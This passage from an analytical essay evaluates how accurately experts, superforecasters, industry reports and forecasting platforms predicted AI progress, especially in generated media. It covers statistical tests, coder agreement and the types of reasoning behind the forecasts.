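The sign test suits dates that a forecaster considers equally likely to be too early or too late, but it can be badly misleading for probabilities. Someone who gives ten events a 10 percent chance each, and sees one happen, is perfectly calibrated. Yet the stated probability was higher than the outcome in nine of the ten cases, so a sign test would give a p-value of 0.02, wrongly suggesting that the forecaster was too bullish. For probabilities, it is better to compare the average forecast with the share of events that happened.

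Testing many groups also produces false positives. Five groups and two kinds of prediction make ten tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

### The tournament of 2022

The best-matched comparison of experts and skilled generalists is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and pandemics. They answered the same questions, argued with each other and could revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, published the first results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

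Four of those answers were about AI's performance on tests. The tests were MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level), QuALITY (comprehension of long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
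|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more on every question. The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The experts' forecasts had an average logarithmic score of −1.6 and the superforecasters' had an average of −2.6, where 0 is perfect.

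Four questions are very few. Even if they were independent, four results in the same direction would give a sign-test probability of 0.125, and these all depended on general progress in language models. The timing of Minerva may explain some of the difference on MATH. Steinhardt notes that the superforecasters initially gave only a 5 percent chance of a score above 55 percent in 2024, probably because they had missed Minerva's result, while the experts may have heard of it just in time. The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts later in the tournament.

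Over all 38 questions, the advantage disappeared. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. The climate questions may explain why. The domain experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, against the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual 0.01 million. On these questions, as with AI, the experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did, but here it made their forecasts less accurate instead of more. Perhaps specialists tend to be hopeful about their own field, and in AI that hope happened to be justified.

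Individual participants in both groups failed to beat a baseline that assumed no change or one that assumed the trend would continue, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change baseline, and no evidence that they beat the trend baseline. The participants far outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, who would have ranked around the 3rd percentile among them.

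The tournament's four AI questions covered language models' reasoning, factual knowledge and reading comprehension. A model could get full marks on all four without writing anything good enough to sell, and none involved making images or video. A superforecaster who underestimated MATH scores did not necessarily underestimate DALL-E 3. The tournament is therefore evidence of how these groups expect AI to progress, but it doesn't belong in a tally of predictions about AI-generated media.

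### Other comparisons of experts and forecasters

Steinhardt's own comparison is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from Hypermind, a crowd forecasting company. The first year's forecasts were much too low. The forecast for MATH was 12.7 percent, and the result was 50.3 percent. A year later he ranked several sets of forecasts, with Metaculus and his own roughly tied for first, followed by those of the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and then Hypermind.

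Steinhardt couldn't grade the tournament's two groups directly in 2023 because they had forecast scores for 2024, so he used the latest Metaculus forecast as a stand-in for the actual results. The superforecasters had given only a 5 percent chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed a certain level, while Metaculus gave a 50 percent chance. For the level that the experts had given a 5 percent chance of being exceeded, Metaculus gave a 30 percent chance. The superforecasters therefore disagreed with Metaculus more than the experts did, though this didn't prove that their forecasts were less accurate. The tournament's later results supported his ranking of the experts above the superforecasters.

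The year before, Steinhardt had thought that experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the change as machine-learning researchers improving their calibration by the second year. Steinhardt explains it more cautiously. His first impression came from hallway conversations, while the tournament experts wrote down numbers and could win some money. Experts who volunteer forecasts may also be better at forecasting than those who don't. Nobody followed the same researchers from one year to the next, so the improvement may only reflect differences in who made the forecasts and how much effort they put in.

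Some participants also had inside information. In the discussion below Steinhardt's post, one person who had entered both the tournament and the Hypermind contest said they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. Another reader objected that people with inside knowledge should use it, because that makes the forecasts more accurate. That is true, but it would also make the contest useless for measuring who forecasts well from public evidence.

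Experts were still underestimating AI progress on some benchmarks years later. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert on a newer panel expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent when the institute published the forecasts.

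### The State of AI Report's predictions

Industry figures seldom grade every prediction they publish, but the State of AI Report, an annual review, does. Each edition ends with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition marks each as a hit, partial or miss. The scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), gives a short reason for each verdict.

| Edition | Hits | Partials | Misses |
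|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 4 | 12 |

The success rate is 54 percent, or 60 percent if partly correct predictions get half credit. The predictions can't be given a Brier score because they have no stated probabilities. A coin toss is the wrong comparison because many of them name fairly unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover.

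One reason for caution about the report is that its author's firm invests in AI companies, so the firm gains if readers expect AI to succeed. According to Benaich's *Full Reference for LLMs*, the author is Nathan Benaich, who runs the venture capital firm Air Street Capital and wrote the editions up to 2022 with Ian Hogarth. He calls the report independent because no AI company or laboratory sponsors it.

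The State of AI Report's authors also grade their own predictions. They admit this in *How Accurate Is the State of AI Report?* and advise readers to be suspicious of the predictions they marked as partly correct. Some of the hits deserve more suspicion. In 2021 the authors predicted that a small model would match the best score on an image-recognition test, 90.88 percent, with a tenth of the parameters. They awarded a hit to a Google model that missed both targets, scoring 89.53 percent with about a fifth of the parameters. In 2023 they predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of specialised chips. The scorecard counts this as a hit and notes that the 2024 edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", although the authors promise on the accuracy page that the original wording never changes.

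The forecasters also gave a partial to their prediction that a generative media company would be investigated for misuse in the 2024 US election, explaining, "Not yet, but there's still time." At least one verdict is harsh, though, because a 2022 forecast that Nvidia would announce a strategic relationship with a company working on general AI got only a partial on the grounds that Nvidia invested in several such companies.

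The scorecard's "Media" category had three graded predictions up to the 2024 edition, two hits and a miss. The miss was a prediction that a video game built around generative AI would break out. The authors made it in 2024, after the period this report covers. Both hits are predictions from 2023. One was that a Hollywood-grade production would use generative AI for visual effects, and the authors cite Netflix and HBO productions as evidence. This was a modest claim, since a single effect would satisfy it.

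The other prediction was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits of 2024. As evidence, the authors say that "Heart on My Sleeve" had "already" done this and that another AI song reached number 27 in Germany. A song that came out before the prediction can't fulfil it, and the German chart is not one of the two they named. On that evidence the prediction failed and was too bullish, so one of their two predictions was correct.

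If the predictions about the song, the image model, the chip company and the election investigation are all counted as misses, the success rate for the four editions falls from 54 to 46 percent. Upgrading the Nvidia prediction would then raise it to 49 percent.

All 12 official misses were events that failed to happen in time. This is weak evidence that investors are too bullish, because the format makes such misses nearly inevitable. Someone who lists events for the coming year can be wrong about them only by expecting too much, unless the list includes forecasts that something will *not* happen, and there were very few of those. The 2022 edition came out seven weeks before ChatGPT and had no prediction about chatbots. Failing to foresee the year's biggest event did not count as a miss, because only listed predictions were scored.

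The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists ten hits and one partial hit, but it is even less useful as a measure of accuracy because the predictions were chosen for being right.

### The five groups compared

The table includes well-known, dated predictions from 2020 to 2023 about AI-generated media that a judge could grade by December 2026. Each person or crowd counts once per cell, using the median for a crowd. A cell gets a verdict only if it has at least three independent sources and they were all too early or all too late; otherwise it stays open.

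| Group | Capability predictions | Consequence predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | **2** (2022 survey and Caplan, both too bearish): open | **0**: open |
| Journalists and other writers | **1** (Alexander on timing, too bullish): open | **2** (Marche too bearish, Schick right about politicians): open |
| Artists | **1** (Russo, too bullish): open | **0**: open |
| Industry figures | **1** (Friedberg on simple games, too bearish): open | **3** (Friedberg on the novel, Riparbelli and the State of AI Report): too bullish |
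| Platforms | **2** (Metaculus on two-minute video and the market on Alexander's bet, both too bullish): open | **1** (RAND's crowd, right): open |

Some of these placements are debatable. Caplan is an economist, not an AI researcher, and Russo could also count as an industry figure. Russo's prediction is judged by his own example of a film made to order. Allen's "art is dead", which has the default deadline, and Marcus's bet are left out because neither is due yet.

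The only verdict here is weak. If errors in either direction were equally likely, three sources would all err in the same direction with probability 0.25 (two-sided sign test). Riparbelli's entry relies on his own recollection, and the State of AI Report could hardly have erred in the other direction. A search rule applied to a fixed set of interviews might well produce a milder result.

The table also can't show that researchers were more pessimistic about AI progress than forecasting platforms, although its two left-hand cells suggest it. Caplan and the surveyed researchers were predicting text, where ChatGPT and GPT-4 exceeded most expectations within months. The platforms were predicting pictures and video, where the final improvements in quality took longer than people hoped. Each group might have made the other's errors if it had answered the other's questions.

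Friedberg appears in both columns, with opposite errors. A larger group that forecast both benchmark results and wider consequences also had a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who were surveyed about the year ahead, most of them fairly junior in AI and expecting rapid progress. Their median forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they expected a score of 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Their errors on consequences were larger and went in both directions. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, about half of the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, three times the real figure. These forecasts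 are too recent for the table, but they count against any rule that enthusiasts always overestimate AI's effects outside the laboratory.

Filling the open cells properly would take a lot of work. If a group's predictions are too late 70 percent of the time, a researcher needs around 50 independent predictions to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias with a sign test. For artists, that means finding around 50 who each named a date.

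## Which ways of reasoning did well or badly

Caplan doubted that AI would soon do well on his exams because most new technologies disappoint. Alexander expected image generators to stop making their worst mistakes because language models had just stopped making many of theirs. Sorting predictions by the reason behind them can show whether some kinds of argument are more reliable than others. It also works for people like Friedberg, who overestimated AI's progress on novels and underestimated it on games.

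Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, sorted predictions by method: models of cause and effect, extended patterns, comparison with similar cases, philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. The last two describe the speaker more than the argument. Predictions about generated media fit better into these six types:

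| Way of reasoning | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | The forecaster names a quantity, gives at least two past values or a rate, and carries it forward |
| Arguing from limits | The forecaster names a feature of the design and says that no system with that feature can do the task |
| Generalising from one demonstration | The only evidence is what one system produced, whether impressive or embarrassing |
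| Assuming little change | The reason is that such things seldom happen, or have not happened so far |
| Naming a comfortable distance | The forecaster gives a number of years, such as "five to ten", with no quantity, mechanism or comparison behind it |
| Going from ability to result | The forecaster moves from what software can make to what people will buy, watch or believe, with no evidence about those people |

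Many predictions fit two rows. The main label should reflect the premise the conclusion depends on most. Crowd forecasts such as RAND's usually come without reasons, so they get no label.

### Labelling without knowing the outcome

People who know that a forecast came true tend to find good reasoning in it. The coders who assign the labels should therefore see only the original argument, without the speaker's name or the result. When readers already know the author, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that they instead imagine the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett making the prediction and check whether it still seems as convincing.

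Two coders should label every prediction separately. Their raw rate of agreement overstates how clear the rules are, because two people choosing at random would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two coders label 50 predictions and agree on 35, their raw agreement is 70 percent. The chance that both would pick a given label at random is the product of their rates of using it.

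| Label | Coder A | Coder B | Both by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Limits | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Demonstration | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Little change | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Comfortable distance | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Ability to result | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 18% |

Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.63, which most researchers would accept. If both coders had given "ability to result" to 80 percent of the predictions and 4 percent to each of the other labels, chance agreement would be about 65 percent, and the same 70 percent agreement would give a kappa of only 0.15.

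The coders are likely to disagree about Marche's estimate that universities would take ten years to adjust to AI essays. He divided the period into stages but based none of them on measurements, so one coder might think he chose a comfortably distant date, and the other that he assumed universities change slowly. The coders should resolve such cases by improving the written rules, then label a fresh batch to see whether kappa rises.

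Confusing who made a prediction with how they reached it can ruin a study. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reported that experts' dates for human-level AI were indistinguishable from other people's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* later pointed out that the study's spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, and Kurzweil and Brooks appeared on both sides of the comparison. Outsiders could find the mistake only because the data had been published.

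### Extending a trend

Trends can continue because thousands of people each make small improvements, and overall progress doesn't depend on any one of them succeeding. Armstrong and colleagues call this "grind" and contrast it with insight, which is much harder to schedule. The accuracy of older forecasts fits this idea. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review of predictions from 1967 in which accuracy was 0.80 for computing and communications but below 0.50 for some other fields. The reviewer thought this was because computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967.

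Alexander's bet on image generators is the clearest scored example from 2022. He compared successive language models on the same questions, expected image models to improve in the same way, and won the bet. But his forecast of "a few months" was about two years too early. His evidence came from a few models and fifteen questions, so it showed the direction of progress far better than its speed.

Small errors in extrapolating a steep trend quickly grow large. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander put GPT-2 at about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 at about 100 billion. Another hundredfold jump would give 10 trillion, and two would give 1,000 trillion. Vitor attributed to him a forecast of 100 trillion by 2022, which falls between the two and was wrong. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) recommends trend forecasts as a simple benchmark for other methods and gives them error margins,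 which public predictions usually lack.

Dan Luu's *futurist predictions* (2022), a review of well-known futurists, found that confidence in exponential growth was a common cause of error. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil started from an inflated figure and assumed the growth would speed up.

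Luu gave Kurzweil 7 percent for accuracy, while Armstrong's volunteers gave him 42 percent. However, Luu used a different list of predictions, and only 27 percent of the volunteers' assessments were plainly "true". Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, rated Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", and has admitted that such verdicts have no clear benchmark. The case against predicting from trends is therefore weaker than it would seem from Luu's score alone, but none of these graders rated Kurzweil close to the 86 percent he claimed.

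### Arguing from limits

Making a system bigger may not help if its design discards information that a task requires. Ramesh and colleagues applied this reasoning well to DALL-E 2's garbled lettering. They blamed the tokens, which engineers could change, and did not claim that correct lettering was impossible.

Vitor's side of the image bet is the only dated prediction in the main score that argued from AI's limits, and it was too pessimistic about AI. Marcus made a related argument about language models. He accepted that each GPT had been better than the last, but thought that more data would not give them a model of the world. Alexander replied with made-up numbers. If GPT-2 solved 20 percent of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 solved 40 percent, he asked, why should the improvement stop before 100 percent? That is a fair question, but two data points can't show that progress won't level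 off.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many reasoning failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, provided it was basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined because he expected the same thing. Since both theories predicted these failures, finding them would not have shown who was right about the design.

The probabilities Alexander published instead are more useful. He gave a 97 percent chance that by 2030 there would be a language model Marcus would admit was significantly better, and a 66 percent chance that there would be one that made few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning. But he gave only a 40 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive without another major change in method. He was much more confident that models would keep improving than he was about how far the existing design would go.

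In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued more broadly from the limits of computers. He correctly predicted that they would struggle with ambiguous language and context, and that the optimism of the time would fade. He also suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities, which was badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues note that he did not foresee that researchers would invent ways around the problems he had identified. Dreyfus is famous partly because so much of his criticism held up, so his record is weak evidence of how often such critics are right.

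### One striking demonstration

A single success is enough to refute a claim that AI will never do something, but forecasters can't tell from it how often AI will succeed or when it will be widely used for that task.

*Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) reviews its author's prediction that by the end of 2022 AI would regularly fool a randomly chosen American in a ten-minute conversation. The prediction was too early, by a few years in the author's estimate. The author blamed an overreaction to stories about Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said that the company's chatbot was sentient. A chatbot could impress one person without being able to pass for human with most people.

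The same forecaster predicted that by 2023 AI would write a book with a mostly consistent plot from about a page of instructions, and graded the prediction A+ because of *Death of an Author*, which the novelist Stephen Marche made with three AI tools. A commenter objected that Marche had guided the software extensively. The objection is right, because a book made that way isn't evidence that AI can write one from a page of instructions.

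People also generalise too far from failures. GPT-3's story about fatal grape juice was a real error, but it would have been wrong to conclude from that one story that language models would never write a coherent one.

Coders need to separate the event that prompted a forecast from the reason for it. For example, when Metaculus members reacted to the PaLM paper in 2022, some were extending a trend in computing power rather than generalising from one model. Kokotajlo made a similar point about his own forecasts, saying that a spectacular release often leads people to rethink the whole question, so their new dates may depend little on the release itself.

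### Assuming little change

Most bold predictions for the next few months fail, so expecting little change is often a good strategy, as it was on RAND's streaming-film question. It works best on subjects that change slowly. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts as long as 25 years on such subjects, including the spread of nuclear weapons, in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

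Caplan's exam forecast used the same approach and was far too pessimistic about AI. Luu attributes Caplan's long winning streak mostly to taking the safe side against people with extreme opinions, and notes that this method can't predict a big change until it is already very likely. Caplan narrowly won his bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, as Britain left a month later.

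A base rate also depends on which past cases the forecaster counts. If Caplan had counted test questions that one language model failed and the next answered, instead of new technologies in general, he would have expected a better grade.

### Naming a comfortable distance

Charles Platt observed that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to put it about 30 years away, a pattern called Platt's Law. Alexander explains that the number is attractive because it is close enough to interest listeners, but so far off that the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

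Forecasters are sometimes right to keep predicting that an event is the same number of years away. If an event has a constant 10 percent chance of happening each year, then until it happens, it always has an even chance of happening within about 6.6 years. Repeating the same forecast makes less sense for a technology that has visibly improved since the last one.

The surveys of 2016 and 2022 offer a test because they asked about the same 32 tasks. If researchers had kept to their original dates, the shift would be zero. If they had kept the same distance from the present, every date would have moved six years later. Alexander's figures, which cover the people who named years, give this distribution:

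| Shift in the median date | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 to 29 years earlier | 5 |
| 1 year later | 8 |
| 2 to 5.5 years later | 12 |
| 6 years later | 5 |
| 7.5 or 8 years later | 2 |

Over six years, the median shift was three years later, halfway between the two patterns. The mean shift was only about one year later, because the predicted dates for three tasks moved much earlier: publishable mathematical theorems by 29 years, a university mathematics competition by 24 and the bestselling novel by 14.

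Researchers also tended to answer in round numbers. In 2016 the median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks. In 2022 it was exactly five years for 16 tasks and exactly ten for another six. For all eight tasks whose predicted date moved by one year, from 2026 to 2027, the median answer had gone from ten years to five. The 2022 group would have had to answer "four years" to keep the date at 2026, and people seldom give that answer, so these eight shifts may be mostly due to rounding.

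Among the six media tasks, the predicted date moved later by two years for the essay, three for the Top 40 song, and one each for the Taylor Swift imitation and open-ended factual questions. Only the task of giving good answers to questions with no definite answer was forecast to be ten years away both times. That forecast fit Platt's Law most closely, and it also had the largest error among these tasks in 2022.

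A later date can reflect new evidence, though. Levermore judged that games and robotics had progressed more slowly than the 2016 researchers expected, so it was reasonable to predict a later date for folding laundry. The two surveys also had mostly different respondents.

Other results contradict a strictly constant distance. Zhang and colleagues questioned some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, and their dates for human-level AI had not changed significantly. The combined date for machines doing every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the distance shrank from 45 years to 38, and by autumn 2023 it was 24. Grace and colleagues report that the average date for the 32 shared tasks moved a year earlier between 2022 and 2023, whereas a constant distance would have moved it a year later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys, and researchers evidently changed their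 forecasts in response.

Earlier predictions of human-level AI also cluster. In the database with the misread column, over a third of the 95 predicted dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. In Armstrong's corrected analysis for AI Impacts, 54 percent of predictions by researchers on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers.

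Individual forecasters who said something was only a few years away had mixed results. Russo's "Two years?" was too early if it meant a film made to order, and Friedberg's "3 or 4 years" for games was too late if simple games count. Neither quotation includes a reason for the number. The habit of naming a number without a reason doesn't make forecasts consistently early or late, because the same "ten years" is too late for one task and too early for another. Alexander suspects this is why the 2016 survey looked so good and the 2022 survey so bad.

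### Going from ability to result

Once AI can do a task, people start using it quickly if the person who benefits can decide alone. A website owner, for example, can publish AI text immediately. The State of AI Report's modest prediction about Hollywood came true because a film studio can use AI for just one visual effect.

Predictions did much worse when they depended on other people accepting the work. Friedberg's predicted novel needed a major publisher, and the State of AI Report's predicted hit song needed millions of listeners. Both predictions were too optimistic. So was a forecast in *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* that AI would write a New York Times bestseller in 2024, at least if the AI's authorship has to be acknowledged. Riparbelli's 95 percent prediction seems to assume the same kind of acceptance, but he recalled the number without giving his argument for it.

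In an older example from Luu's review, the futurist Patrick Dixon saw in 1998 that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have many of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price, but few households had any use for many lines, and mobile phones and the internet met the need another way.

Predictions about consequences did better when they started from what people wanted. Schick expected politicians to call genuine recordings fake because doing so would be useful to them. The 2022 predictions included news of a major lawsuit over artwork used to train AI, which arrived on time. Artists had a grievance and could sue, so the forecast didn't depend on audiences changing their habits.

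### Forecasters with one big idea

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied experts' political forecasts, found that their style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their experience or education did. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), he explains his two types of thinker, foxes and hedgehogs, with an ancient Greek line: the fox knows many things, "but the hedgehog knows one big thing".

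Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives his results on a scale where higher is better.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Simple extrapolation of each case | 0.025 to 0.035 |
| More elaborate statistical models | 0.07 |

Hedgehogs even did worse in their own fields than outside them. Rules that assumed recent frequencies would continue did no better than hedgehogs, which is another reason to choose base rates carefully.

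Luu reached a similar conclusion from different material. The futurists who applied one or two big ideas to everything scored 10 percent or less where their predictions were specific enough to grade, while the programmer Steve Yegge, who wrote about the industry he worked in, scored about 50 percent. Luu took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia but chose the more accurate forecasters from memory, and admits this may have biased the comparison.

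The predictions about generated media support part of this. Simple trend extrapolation was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, as in Tetlock's data. Deep knowledge was less reliable than Luu's examples suggest, since the surveyed AI researchers knew the field well and still greatly underestimated AI text generation in 2022. Nobody can test the hedgehog result on this collection yet, because most people in it have one or two scored entries, and showing that someone applies one idea to everything takes many predictions on several subjects.

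*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the explanations of the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters on a public forecasting site. The best wrote at greater length, quoted outside sources more often, expressed more uncertainty and paid more attention to past events. Using only the text, a program could tell skilled from unskilled forecasters about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But everyone on that site also had to state a probability, so a phrase like "it seems unlikely" explained a number. Friedberg said "we could see" without giving a probability, so crediting him for the hedge would reward vagueness.

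### Do the labels flatter the winners?

The predictions discussed above were labelled with their outcomes already known, and this is the main objection to drawing any conclusion from the labels. Alexander's evidence counts as a "trend" partly because several models had improved. If he had lost, a critic could have said that he generalised from one lucky retest of GPT-3, and Vitor's confidence might have looked like a sound understanding of the design.

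Judging arguments by the evidence of their time can favour the side that turned out to be wrong. In 1955 four leading scientists proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, where ten people would try to make machines use language and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance in two months. Armstrong and colleagues consider the plan well reasoned for its time, and think any reasonable observer would have trusted it over the criticism of Dreyfus, an outsider. The plan failed, and much of Dreyfus's criticism held up.

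Hiding forecasters' names from the coders would reduce the problem, but coders would still recognise well-known examples such as a horse riding an astronaut. Labelling predictions that are still open would be safer. Marcus's prediction about novels runs to 2029 and Alexander's probabilities for language models run to 2030, so coders could label both now, when nobody can adjust the labels to suit the results.

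Defenders of arguments from limits also reply that such an argument can be right about the mechanism but wrong about the date. Marcus said that image generators did not properly connect grammar with pictures. Open models still failed most requests for things like "a non-red cup" in 2026, so a record that contains only dates would leave out what he got right.

It is fair to defend a failed forecast as "right about the mechanism" if the mechanism has its own entry, with a test it could fail. For Marcus, one such test would be whether a larger system of the same basic design draws reversed scenes as reliably as ordinary ones. Without a test, anyone could defend any failed forecast this way. The same rule should apply to people whose dates were right. Dixon correctly predicted that people would back up their files online, but he reasoned that floppy disks were too small, when larger portable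 disks were already common.

Separate entries would not help Vitor much, because he thought a proper solution would need human-level AI, and GPT-4o passed all five prompts without being close to that. He could still argue that passing five prompts is not a proper solution.
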